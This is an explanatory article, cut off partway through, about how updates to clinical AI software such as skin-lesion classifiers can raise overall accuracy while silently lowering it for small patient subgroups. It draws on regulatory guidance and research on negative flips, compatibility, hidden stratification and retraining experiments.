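# Clinical AI Updates That Raise Average Accuracy but Lower It for a Specialist's Patients

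## How clinical AI is updated, and what a silent regression is

Hospitals and clinics use software that estimates, from an image or a patient's record, whether someone has a disease or is likely to become seriously ill. The makers keep changing this software after selling it. They retrain it on more patients, give it new kinds of data, or change the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A new version can be more accurate across all patients but less accurate for one kind of patient.

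Suppose a dermatologist has spent two years using a program that scores photographs of skin lesions, and has learned when to rely on it. It does well on ordinary dark melanomas, and in her experience it has also caught most of the unpigmented ones, which look pink or skin-coloured and are easy to mistake for something harmless. So when she is unsure about a pink lump, a low score reassures her. Then the supplier replaces the model, but the screen looks the same. If the new model is worse at detecting unpigmented melanomas, she may go on trusting low scores because of the old model's record for a long time before she discovers the problem.

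### From a score to advice

The output clinicians see varies widely by product. NICE's *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma* (2022), a briefing from the institute that advises the health service in England, covers four skin-lesion products. One, nomela, shows either "no evidence of melanoma" or "melanoma not excluded". SkinVision, a phone app for patients, sorts lesions into three levels of risk. Moleanalyzer pro gives a score between 0 and 1, and the doctor decides which score justifies a biopsy. Other software only prioritizes patients. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the hypothetical example of a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest radiographs and flags suspicious images in the radiologist's queue so that she can read them first.

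Most of these outputs are based on a score, which is turned into advice using a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a lesion that scores 0.62 gets a referral and one that scores 0.41 does not. Whoever chooses the threshold decides how many false alarms the clinic will accept for each cancer it catches. If the manufacturer doesn't supply one, as with Moleanalyzer pro, each doctor ends up using her own.

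Four measures of accuracy recur in the evidence. For the examples, suppose that a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas.

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags. If it flags 90 of the 100 melanomas, its sensitivity is 90%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. If it leaves 720 of the 900 harmless lesions alone, its specificity is 80%.
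- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. At 0.90, the melanoma has the higher score in nine out of ten such pairs.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. FDA, in its glossary of digital-health terms, gives the example of a model that predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer: about 20 in every 100 patients who receive that prediction should turn out to have it.

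One of these measures can change while another stays the same. An update that halved every score would keep the lesions in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, and the supplier could truthfully report this. But the predicted risks would now be wrong by a factor of two, and no lesion could score above 0.5. A doctor whose own rule was to biopsy lesions scoring above 0.5 would no longer find any that met it. Real updates are rarely this crude, but a milder shift of the same kind would be much harder to notice.

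### The kinds of update

A model update, in the broad sense that matters to a patient, is any change to deployed software that can change its output for the same case. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the changes that manufacturers describe in their FDA filings and gives an example product for each kind.

Retraining keeps the model's task the same but uses data from more patients or newer ones. For example, the maker of BriefCase, a program that helps decide which scans need urgent reading, returned to FDA with a version trained on a larger dataset. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, distinguish training from scratch on everything collected so far, training on only the most recent batch, and training on a random sample of all past batches. The choice matters for uncommon conditions. If a model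 is trained on only the latest batch and that batch contains no unpigmented melanomas, nothing in the training preserves its accuracy on them. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, lists it among the known difficulties of models that learn over time.

A manufacturer can also add an input. Mammoscreen, which reads breast X-rays, originally accepted flat images and later also accepted three-dimensional ones. Other software might add the patient's age or a blood test result, which raises the question of what happens to patients who have never had the test.

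Changing the architecture means rebuilding the model's internal structure, as Caption Health did when it simplified its neural network. The product's stated purpose stays the same, and the patients in the training data may be the same too, but a rebuilt network will usually get a somewhat different set of cases wrong.

The last kind of update, moving a threshold, involves no learning, and Wu and colleagues have no category for it. It is the easiest to reason about. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 flags more lesions, so sensitivity can only rise or stay level, and specificity can only fall or stay level. Raising it does the opposite in every subgroup, but by different amounts. The patients who lose most are those whose cancers scored just above the old threshold. If unpigmented melanomas have always scored only slightly above it, they are the cancers the model will start to miss.

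Updates also differ in how they reach the clinic. FDA asks manufacturers who plan changes in advance to state whether software or people will put each change into effect, how often changes will come, and whether every customer will get the same one. Where changes are local, two hospitals can own the same product and run different models. (The 2024 document is no longer the latest: the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the final guidance that the agency issued in August 2025.)

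### Fixed between releases, or learning in use

Clinical AI can change continuously, although nearly everything above assumes that each update happens on a particular date. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at FDA, describes three arrangements. A locked model does not change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting itself by training on data from incoming patients. The paper uses the term "adaptive AI" for a model between these two, which learns in separate steps, each producing a new version that someone can test.

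Hospitals now usually use software that stays fixed between releases. Burgon and colleagues describe this as the traditional arrangement for deployed devices, and regulation encourages it. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies check most medical devices before sale. Their joint position, in Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), is that devices that teach themselves in the field are not "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them within the limits of the original validation. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, observe that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes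 after it reaches the market.

This evidence shows what regulators will accept, which may differ from what hospitals run. Hospitals that build their own tools face lighter European rules, and the statements above do not cover them. Product descriptions can also be ambiguous. NICE reports that DERM, a British skin-lesion product, does not update itself, and that Moleanalyzer pro uses machine learning "to continuously update the algorithm". The quoted phrase could mean that the software learns from each clinic's patients as it works, or only that the company retrains it often. NICE's briefing also lists a version number for Moleanalyzer pro, 3.4, which fits retraining by the company better.

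*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* argues for systems that adapt continually while in use, but concedes that tasks with a highly predictable structure, such as diagnosis from images, are less likely to benefit than tasks such as writing notes. For a lesion classifier, then, the realistic case is still a numbered release that replaces an earlier one. This makes an update easier to check, because the old and new versions can be compared.

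### Why manufacturers cannot simply leave a model alone

Even if the supplier had left the dermatologist's program unchanged, its accuracy could still have changed. FDA uses the term data drift for a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. The causes it lists include changes in patients, in disease trends and in how clinics collect data. A new camera with warmer colours is enough to make today's photographs differ from the ones in the training set, and so is a new referral policy that sends the clinic younger patients with earlier lesions.

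Early detection software for mammograms raised detection rates in its clinical evaluations, but later studies found little benefit to women. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the move from film to digital images and partly to changes in how clinicians worked with the software. They also tested models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and found that the AUROC fell by as much as 0.18 when a model was used on patients from a different hospital. This shows how much accuracy can depend on whose X-rays a model is given, but not how fast a model decays, because the experiment compared hospitals rather than years.

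How fast accuracy falls in practice is less certain than the general claim that it falls. Burgon and colleagues write only that locked models "may" decay. They list four typical reasons for a new version: a known change in the input, an observed drop in performance, a large store of new training data, or better technology. Only the second requires anyone to have seen the old model get worse. A company may well replace a model that works well for a particular clinic in order to improve results elsewhere.

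### What counts as a subgroup regression

Drift and updates can both lower accuracy, and to blame the update one has to separate them. Burgon and colleagues do this with a subtraction. They run the new model and the old model on the same current cases, and call the difference "learning":

learning = (new model's score on the new cases) − (old model's score on the new cases)

Their toy example shows why the second term matters. Measured accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update, but only because the new test cases were easier. The old model would also have scored 0.8 on them, so the learning is zero.

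The same subtraction works on part of the patients. A subgroup is any defined part of the cases, such as one lesion type, one group of patients, or the people who have not had a certain test. A subgroup regression is a fall in accuracy on that subgroup after an update, whatever happens to the average. Here are invented figures for the dermatologist's two versions, both run on the same 100 melanomas:

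| | Melanomas | Old version flags | New version flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 90 | 82 (91%) | 88 (98%) |
| Unpigmented | 10 | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 90 (90%) | 93 (93%) |

The supplier can correctly announce that overall sensitivity rose from 90% to 93%, even though it fell from 80% to 50% for the patients about whom the dermatologist most wanted a second opinion.

A claim of regression has to specify which measure fell. An update that flags fewer lesions of every kind may improve specificity and worsen sensitivity in the same subgroup, and whether that is a regression depends on what the clinician used the software for. Some changes also don't appear in any group figure. Bilionis and colleagues point out that retraining can change the predictions for individual patients while overall performance hardly moves, because new errors replace old ones in roughly equal number.

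### Three ways for a regression to be silent

A regression is silent when the people who would act on it have not heard about it and cannot easily detect it. The same regression can therefore be silent to some people and not to others. For example, a manufacturer may know about a regression that is silent to every clinic using the product.

A regression can be silent simply because nobody announces the update. According to NICE, all four of the melanoma products need version updates, which suppliers can carry out remotely. Even a public record of an update may tell a clinician little. Some of the filings that Wu and colleagues read refer to "additional algorithmic enhancements" without indicating whether the company retrained the model or redesigned it. FDA guidance suggests that manufacturers planning changes consider how users will learn of an update, how version information will appear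 beside the output, and whether users may decline the new version, but the guidance is not binding.

Announcing an update doesn't help a specialist if the supplier has no separate figures for the subgroup. The supplier in the example could write to every customer about the rise from 90% to 93% and still tell the dermatologist nothing about unpigmented melanomas, quite possibly because the company had never counted them separately. In its 2022 briefing, NICE warned that the melanoma products had not been tested on rare skin cancers. Without an earlier figure for a cancer, nobody can calculate a fall. A manufacturer's choice of target can also hide a fall. In another of FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, and the new version passes if its mean sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the old one. The mean can stay within that margin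 even if sensitivity for one group of patients falls well outside it. FDA's list of questions includes how the manufacturer will identify changes in patient subpopulations, which suggests that the agency does not expect the mean to show them.

The third way a regression can stay silent would remain even if the clinic knew about the update and wanted to check it, because many of the errors do not show in daily work. When the software wrongly flags a harmless mole, the biopsy comes back clear within days and the doctor sees the mistake. When it wrongly passes a melanoma and the doctor agrees, the patient goes home. The cancer may be found a year later at a different clinic, and by then nobody is likely to connect it with a software release. Errors are even harder to notice when the software orders a queue, since the radiologist eventually reads every image and a patient ranked too low has only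 waited longer than she should have. A loss of specificity therefore tends to bring complaints, while a loss of sensitivity tends to make the clinic quieter, which staff could easily mistake for an improvement.

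## Theory: why the average can rise while one group's accuracy falls

In the invented figures for the dermatologist's program, sensitivity rose by 3 points overall but fell by 30 points for unpigmented melanomas. This can happen without any unusual cause, because overall accuracy gives every case the same weight, so a group with few cases has little effect on it.

### The weighted average

Accuracy is the share of all cases, diseased and healthy, that the software gets right. However one divides the cases into groups,

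overall accuracy = sum over all groups of (the group's share of cases × accuracy on the group)

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 lesions, 300 are of a rare type. An update raises accuracy on the common lesions from 88% to 91% but lowers it on the rare type from 84% to 72%.

before: 0.97 × 88% + 0.03 × 84% = 87.9%

after: 0.97 × 91% + 0.03 × 72% = 90.4%

The 12-point loss on the rare type lowers the average by about 0.4 points, because that type makes up 3% of the cases, while the 3-point gain on all other cases raises it by 2.9. Even if the new version got all 300 rare lesions wrong, the average would still rise to 88.3%.

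The same identity holds for sensitivity if the groups are weighted by their shares of the diseased cases, and for specificity if they are weighted by their shares of the healthy ones. It doesn't hold for AUROC, which is computed from pairs of patients who may belong to different groups.

The shares of common and rare lesions also have to stay the same. If a supplier tests the old version on a set with 50% rare lesions and the new version on a set with 3%, accuracy can fall on both types while the average rises. For example, if accuracy falls from 88% to 87% on common lesions and from 84% to 83% on rare ones, the average rises from 86.0% to 86.9%. Running both versions on the same cases, as Burgon and colleagues do in their subtraction, removes this problem.

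### Flips and compatibility

A group's accuracy is itself a net figure, since an update can break some answers and repair others. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper from Amazon on image classifiers, call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip. Cases on which both versions are right, or both wrong, make no difference to the comparison, so

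change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / all cases

The example might look like this:

| | Lesions | Right before | Negative flips | Positive flips | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,700 | 8,536 | 194 | 485 | 8,827 |
| Rare | 300 | 252 | 48 | 12 | 216 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,788 | 242 | 497 | 9,043 |

The new version changed the answers for 739 lesions, correcting 497 and introducing errors in 242, for a net gain of 255. A doctor who relies on the AI's answers would now be wrong about those 242 lesions, when the old version would have led them to the right answer.

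Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, worried about exactly this doctor. In their illustration, she has learned that she can trust a 95% accurate program about elderly patients when it predicts who will return to hospital. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes its mistakes on the elderly. (They also had paid volunteers play a game with a software adviser, and scores fell after an update of this kind.) They proposed a measure of how much of the old version's correct behaviour survives, which Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, call backwards trust compatibility:

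compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The old version got 252 lesions of the rare type right, and the new one still gets 204 of those right, so compatibility for that type is 204/252, or 0.81. For the common lesions it is 8,342/8,536, or 0.98, and over all lesions it is 8,546/8,788, or 0.97. If a supplier reported only overall accuracy and overall compatibility, the dermatologist would still see no sign of the problem with the rare type.

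Overall compatibility could not have fallen below 0.89, the value it would have if all 957 of the new version's errors were ones the old version had not made. Ötles and colleagues derive a similar lower limit for their alternative measure, which needs no threshold because it compares how the two versions rank patients.

They want an alternative because compatibility depends on where the thresholds are set. In their example, two models both rank every sick patient above every healthy one, yet compatibility is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 depending on the threshold the developer picks for the new model. A low value may therefore reflect only a badly placed threshold, which a supplier can fix more easily than a model that has stopped recognising a disease.

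### What the training data do to a small group

A group's accuracy can fall partly because the usual training objective, as Bansal and colleagues point out, depends only on the correct answer and the new model's prediction. It doesn't include the old version's predictions, so training gives no extra weight to cases the old version got right. Several things can then lower a group's accuracy, and one update may involve more than one of them.

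Retraining usually changes the mix of patients in the training data. Training adjusts a model to make its errors small over the whole training set, so if a group's share of that set drops from 10% to 2%, its errors count for a fifth of what they did. Added patients can also have a different rate of disease or death. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on the intensive-care records of 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. Accuracy for a minority group tended to fall when the added data moved the model's average prediction for that group away from the group's actual outcome rate. A larger gap between the two raises the minimum error rate. If 15% of a group die and the model predicts death for 5%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group.

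Their results include real cases where average accuracy rose while one group's fell. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". In a second dataset, adding elective patients to the training data raised accuracy on urgent patients by 0.9 points overall but lowered it by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. Both of the groups that lost accuracy are very small, however. The second dataset has only 16 Hispanic patients among its 746 urgent admissions, so the 1.1-point fall amounts to less than one patient, averaged over repeated runs. "Other" patients at the first hospital would number about 20 in a test set of 400.

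Adding more patients from the group that loses accuracy may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tried this and found that neither the number of patients added from a group nor the group's share of the training data reliably predicted whether its accuracy would improve. A group's size is also a poor guide to its accuracy within a single model. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to predict death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients and 0.91 for Asian patients, even though the data included over four times as many Black patients.

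A related cause is that a model applies the same weights to everybody. When it gains a new input, training estimates the weights on the old inputs again, and this can rearrange patients who don't have the new input at all. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, prove this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs:

score = (weights × old inputs) + (terms that are zero for patients without the new data) + constant

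For two patients who both lack the new data, the middle terms are zero and the constant is the same, so their order depends only on the old inputs. If an update reverses their order, it must have changed the weights on the old inputs.

Suppose an old model gives 2 points for a fast pulse and 1.5 for being over 75. The update adds a blood test that carries much of the same information as the pulse, and the points for a fast pulse drop to 1. Among patients who haven't had the blood test, a younger one with a fast pulse now ranks below one over 75 with a normal pulse. When Siddappa and colleagues added laboratory results to emergency-department models, untested patients moved down the alert lists.

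Catastrophic forgetting also works through shared weights. If engineers continue training the old model on new cases alone, each step changes weights that earlier training had partly tuned for lesion types missing from the new cases. Retraining from scratch on all the data ever collected avoids this, if the company still has the data and the right to use them.

### Data from another hospital

Adding data from another hospital can introduce a false clue. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined pairs of public chest X-ray collections. In one collection 6.8% of the images have a pneumonia label, and in another 1.3% do. In the pooled data, knowing which hospital an image came from helps to predict pneumonia, although it doesn't help within either hospital alone. Networks easily detect an X-ray's origin from marks and image qualities that have nothing to do with the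 lungs.

A model that relies on this clue becomes more accurate on what Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group, which is pneumonia at the hospital where it is common and healthy lungs at the hospital where pneumonia is rare. It becomes less accurate on the leftover group, which is pneumonia where it is rare and healthy lungs where pneumonia is common.

They made 108 comparisons between a model trained on one hospital and a model trained on two, testing both on patients from both hospitals. For each model, they found the worst group, meaning the combination of hospital and diagnosis with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was lower for the two-hospital model in 47 comparisons, or 43%. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for the shortcut group and fell for the leftover group, which is good evidence that the false clue was responsible. The 43% doesn't estimate how often an update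 helps most patients and harms a few, because it includes cases where the average didn't rise, and the worst group can differ between the two models.

Rebalancing the data so that both hospitals have the same rate of disease removes the correlation between hospital and disease. This often helped, but not always in the settings where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, partly because balancing means throwing images away.

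Even without a false clue, outside data can make the training set less like the patients whom the hospital actually treats. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, express this with a simplified formula. If a hospital has n₁ cases of its own at distance d₁ from its future patients, and it adds outside cases at distance d₂ until there are n in total, then

distance of the whole set = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

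If 1,500 local cases are at a distance of 0.1 and outside cases are at 0.5, adding 1,500 outside cases raises the average distance to 0.3, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.4. Real distances between datasets rarely average this neatly, and Shen and colleagues prove a more general version with extra conditions. More cases also make a model's estimates steadier. The balance between this benefit and the harm from greater distance can differ from group to group, so the same addition may help one group and harm another.

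Shen and colleagues tested the effect of adding data from other hospitals on mortality prediction at twelve intensive-care hospitals. At one, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, but accuracy for the worst-off group fell from 75% to 50%. At another, the same strategy raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to small samples, which seems right. According to Tan and colleagues, who used the same database, 42 of the 2,529 patients at the first hospital were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients.

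### Thresholds, labels, chance and feedback

A new model's scores are often higher or lower than the old one's, so the supplier resets the threshold. If there is one threshold for everyone, its position depends largely on the common cases. Suppose the new model generally gives pigmented lesions higher scores but scores unpigmented ones as before. To keep specificity at 80%, the supplier moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The clinic no longer gets warnings about unpigmented melanomas that score between 0.5 and 0.6, although the model is no worse at telling them from harmless lumps.

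The diagnoses used as training labels may also change. A supplier might switch from pathologists' reports to diagnoses that a program extracts from hospital records. These are cheaper, but less reliable for some conditions than for others. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The "abnormal" label was present for 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. A model trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Degenerative disease is also harder to see, so the labels may not fully explain the lower score. If a supplier tests the model against the same poor labels, it may not find the problem, because some missed cases will match a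 wrong label and count as correct.

Some flips are due to chance. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image network, trained on the same everyday photographs from different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the test images without improving accuracy.

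At that rate, about 31 of the 300 rare lesions would flip, and the group's accuracy would typically move up or down by about 2 points. The swings could be larger if similar-looking lesions tend to flip together, which seems likely. Still, a 12-point fall would be hard to explain by chance.

Finally, the old version can influence the data that train the new one. In the readmission example, a high score gets a patient into a support programme. If the programme prevents returns to hospital, the records will show that patients like these mostly stayed well, and a model retrained on those records may score them as low risk. In the skin clinic, a low score on a pink lump can mean that nobody takes a biopsy, so the lump enters the next training set as harmless or not at all. The more closely doctors follow the software, the fewer of its misses they will find and record. The size of this effect is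 difficult to measure, because one would need to know what the doctors would have done without the old version's advice.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

All of these calculations assume that someone has marked which lesions are of the rare type, but often nobody has. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do much worse, with consequences for patients. For example, a dataset may label a tumour only as "lung cancer", whether it is solid or partly solid, and whether it is in the middle of the lung or at its edge.

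Their clearest example is a model that detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible, and found that AUROC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who may die if the condition is missed.

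An update that made the model rely even more on drains could raise its overall AUROC while lowering its AUROC for untreated patients, although the study did not compare versions of the model. Without drain labels, the supplier couldn't calculate the AUROC for untreated patients before or after the update.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups:

- An expert can list the subtypes in advance and label the test cases accordingly. On hip X-rays this showed a sensitivity of 98% over 643 fractures and 90% for the 38 subtle ones. It finds only the subtypes that the expert thought of.
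- An expert can look through the errors for a pattern, as with the drains. A rare subtype may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.
- A program can sort cases into clusters that look alike to the network. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few. For the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters meant little.

Recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), like similar papers, tries to identify patient groups when records are incomplete. It notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have. For example, a hospital usually records a patient's age and sex but may not record whether a lesion was pink. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a problem with clustering a network's internal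 representations. Training encourages the network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine took the image, so the representations may not separate the cases this variation affects.

An update offers one extra way to find a subgroup whose accuracy fell. If the supplier knows the correct diagnosis for each case, it can list the negative flips without knowing any subgroup. In the example, 48 of the 242 negative flips, or 20%, belong to a type that makes up 3% of the lesions. A dermatologist reading the list would have a fair chance of noticing this.

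### Good ranking within a group, poor ranking overall

Even if the supplier has labels for unpigmented lesions and reports a separate AUROC for them, an unchanged AUROC doesn't rule out a loss. Suppose the update lowers every unpigmented lesion's score by 0.3. An unpigmented melanoma that scored 0.7 now scores 0.4, and a harmless unpigmented lump that scored 0.4 now scores 0.1. The melanoma still scores higher than the lump, so the AUROC within the group stays the same. But the melanoma now ranks below harmless pigmented lesions with scores of 0.5 and 0.6, so it comes later on a list sorted by risk. At a threshold of 0.5, the software no longer flags it.

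Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, distinguish within-group discrimination, which is how well a model ranks a group's members against one another, from group-level discrimination, which is how well it ranks them against everybody. Their group-level AUROC uses all pairs of one diseased and one healthy person in which at least one belongs to the group. They applied both measures to PREVENT, an equation for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, using the records of 166,088 Americans. Within-group AUROC was nearly the same for Hispanic patients (0.781) and everyone else (0.777), but group-level AUROC was lower for Hispanic patients (0.710, compared with 0.785).

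But Wang and colleagues also calculated a version that accounts for how soon each patient fell ill, and that figure was higher for the Hispanic patients (0.841 against 0.775). The study therefore supports the claim that within-group figures can miss differences between groups, but it is unclear from these numbers which group the equation serves worse.

The group-level measure could also miss the dermatologist's problem. When all of a group's scores fall, its diseased members rank too low against healthy people from other groups, but its healthy members rank more reliably below diseased people from other groups. The measure pools both comparisons, so the gain can cancel the loss. Comparing only the group's diseased members with healthy people from other groups would show the loss. Wang and colleagues discuss existing measures that do this, but object that they produce a large number of values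 when there are many groups. That is less of a drawback for a specialist concerned with one group.

### When more data helps everyone, and when the loss is a choice

None of these mechanisms makes a loss inevitable. If a model can tell a rare lesion from a common one and has enough examples of both, learning more about the common kind needn't lower its accuracy on the rare kind. Adding data often helps every group. In the intensive-care experiments of Tan and colleagues, the median additional source raised accuracy by 0.6 points for Black patients, 0.7 for White patients and 1.2 for "Other", though the worst choice of source lowered it by 3 to 4 points in each group. Worst-group accuracy did not fall in 61 of the 108 comparisons by Compton and colleagues. For detecting an enlarged heart, which is easier to see than pneumonia, adding data from a second hospital almost always improved it.

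Developers can also train a model to avoid regressions. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old version, with extra weight on the cases the old version had got right. In their tests on everyday photographs, negative flips fell from 6.4% of cases to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. The penalty protects the old version's correct answers in general, but does not guarantee that a rare group will benefit proportionately.

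Other losses are deliberate. In the example, 291 more of the common lesions are classified correctly and 36 fewer of the rare ones, and a health service might accept that. It would depend on what the errors are, since accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each. The loss may do no harm if dermatologists biopsy every lesion of the rare type anyway, but it could be serious if they have been using low scores to decide which ones not to biopsy.

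We cannot determine from theory how often clinical updates raise average accuracy while lowering it for one group. The weighted-average identity also holds for an update that helps every group, and each of the causes above may be common or rare in commercial products. The experiments that illustrate these causes used research models, and several of the most striking falls involve only a few patients. Measuring the rate would require running successive versions of many products on the same cases, with enough labelled cases in the small groups to distinguish a real fall from chance.

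## Experiments that retrain clinical models on newer patients

Researchers who don't have access to a manufacturer's old and new versions can train their own model, update it with later patients, and see which patients it then serves better or worse. Several groups have done this with hospital records. Most of the subgroup changes they found are modest, but in one experiment an update made a chest X-ray model perform much worse at the hospital where the researchers had first trained it.

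### Replaying old records in order

Researchers usually use old records to simulate the arrival of new patients. They sort the records by date and divide them into batches. They train a first version of the model on the earliest batch and test it on the second, then train another version that may use both batches and test it on the third, and so on. They already know what happened to each patient, so they can score every version immediately instead of waiting years. They also test the unchanged first version on the same patients as each later version, so they can make the same subtraction as Burgon and colleagues.

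Researchers who retrain a clinical model on newer patients have to decide which patients to test it on. Testing on the next batch of patients is closest to real use, but that batch may be harder or easier than the one before. Researchers can instead test every version on the same patients, held back from all training, though these are a poorer guide to next year's patients. Some researchers use both.

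A replay scores the same patients with both versions, so it is better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison in a working clinic, where the patients, staff and software may all change at once. But no doctor acts on either version's output in a replay, so it can't show whether a doctor would have noticed the new errors.

### Four ways to retrain a diabetes model

Bilionis and colleagues replayed glucose-monitor records from 496 Americans under 20 with type 1 diabetes, covering about 11,300 patient-weeks in four datasets. Their model predicts whether a coming week will be high-risk, defined as having more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL that last at least three hours. They split each dataset by date into six batches, with each patient in only one batch. They then compared no retraining with retraining on all past batches, on the latest batch alone, and on a random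 sample from all past batches about as large as one batch.

The table gives the average AUROC for each strategy, and the average difference in sensitivity between two groups of children, in percentage points.

| Training data for each update | AUROC | Girls and boys | Older and younger | Carer's education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
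| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on the latest batch alone was the worst of the three ways to retrain, with almost the same AUROC as not retraining at all. The amount of data was not the main reason, because the random sample was about the same size and its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher, matching that of full retraining. The more likely reason is that the latest batch had too little variety. With about 124 children in six batches, each batch has around 20, so a model trained on one batch learns from repeated weeks of a few children who joined at about the same time. A random sample of weeks from several batches would usually include more children, and a week from a new child probably improves the model more than another week from a child already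 in the training data.

The evidence on subgroups is weaker. Bilionis and colleagues write that latest-batch retraining consistently increased disparities between groups. On average, its sensitivity gaps were larger than those of the other two retraining methods for age, education and income, but its gap for sex was the smallest of all. AUROC differed between groups by 0.07 to 0.11 under every strategy, and no strategy was best throughout.

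These gaps are also absolute values, which causes two problems. First, chance alone produces a gap. Holding back 10% of a dataset leaves about 12 children, perhaps six girls and six boys, and two groups that small will nearly always differ even if the model works equally well for both. Bilionis and colleagues repeated the split with different random choices, but averaging absolute gaps doesn't cancel this effect, because none of them can be negative. Second, an absolute gap doesn't show which group was ahead. If the gap for family income shrinks, poorer children may have gained, or richer children may have lost.

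They also counted all flips, positive and negative, between consecutive versions. Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped at each retraining, but they did not report this range separately for each strategy. They called a child's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped. Unstable predictions were more common among older children than younger ones (4.2% vs. 1.3%), children from lower-income families than higher-income ones (5.4% vs. 3.6%), and girls than boys (5.2% vs. 4.2%). With about 500 children in the study, the difference between girls and boys amounts to two or three children.

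As a safeguard, Bilionis and colleagues had the model withhold its prediction when a week looked unlike anything in the training data. This generally improved accuracy on the remaining weeks, but the model withheld predictions more often for children in poorer families. The rate of withheld predictions was high for 8.4% of these children and 5.3% of children in richer families.

These results come from a weak model, with an AUROC of 0.65, that few clinics would buy. The comparison between training strategies may still hold for better models, though the gaps could be larger or smaller.

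### Ten years of surgery at Veterans Affairs hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, avoided the problem of tiny test sets by using records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another.

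Maintenance was based only on the whole patient population, as is current practice. A program monitored calibration and raised an alert when calibration worsened. A statistical test on recent cases then selected the mildest option that would help. The options were to keep the model as it was, shift every predicted risk up or down, stretch or compress the range of risks, or adjust the risks along a curve. Over the decade, the model for death was corrected twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmission six times.

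These updates change a model much less than retraining does. Shifting or stretching the predicted risks keeps patients in the same order, so at a fixed threshold it has a similar effect to moving the threshold. For example, updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration to at least their original levels, but lowered its sensitivity to below its original 69%. The unchanged copy had meanwhile become more sensitive.

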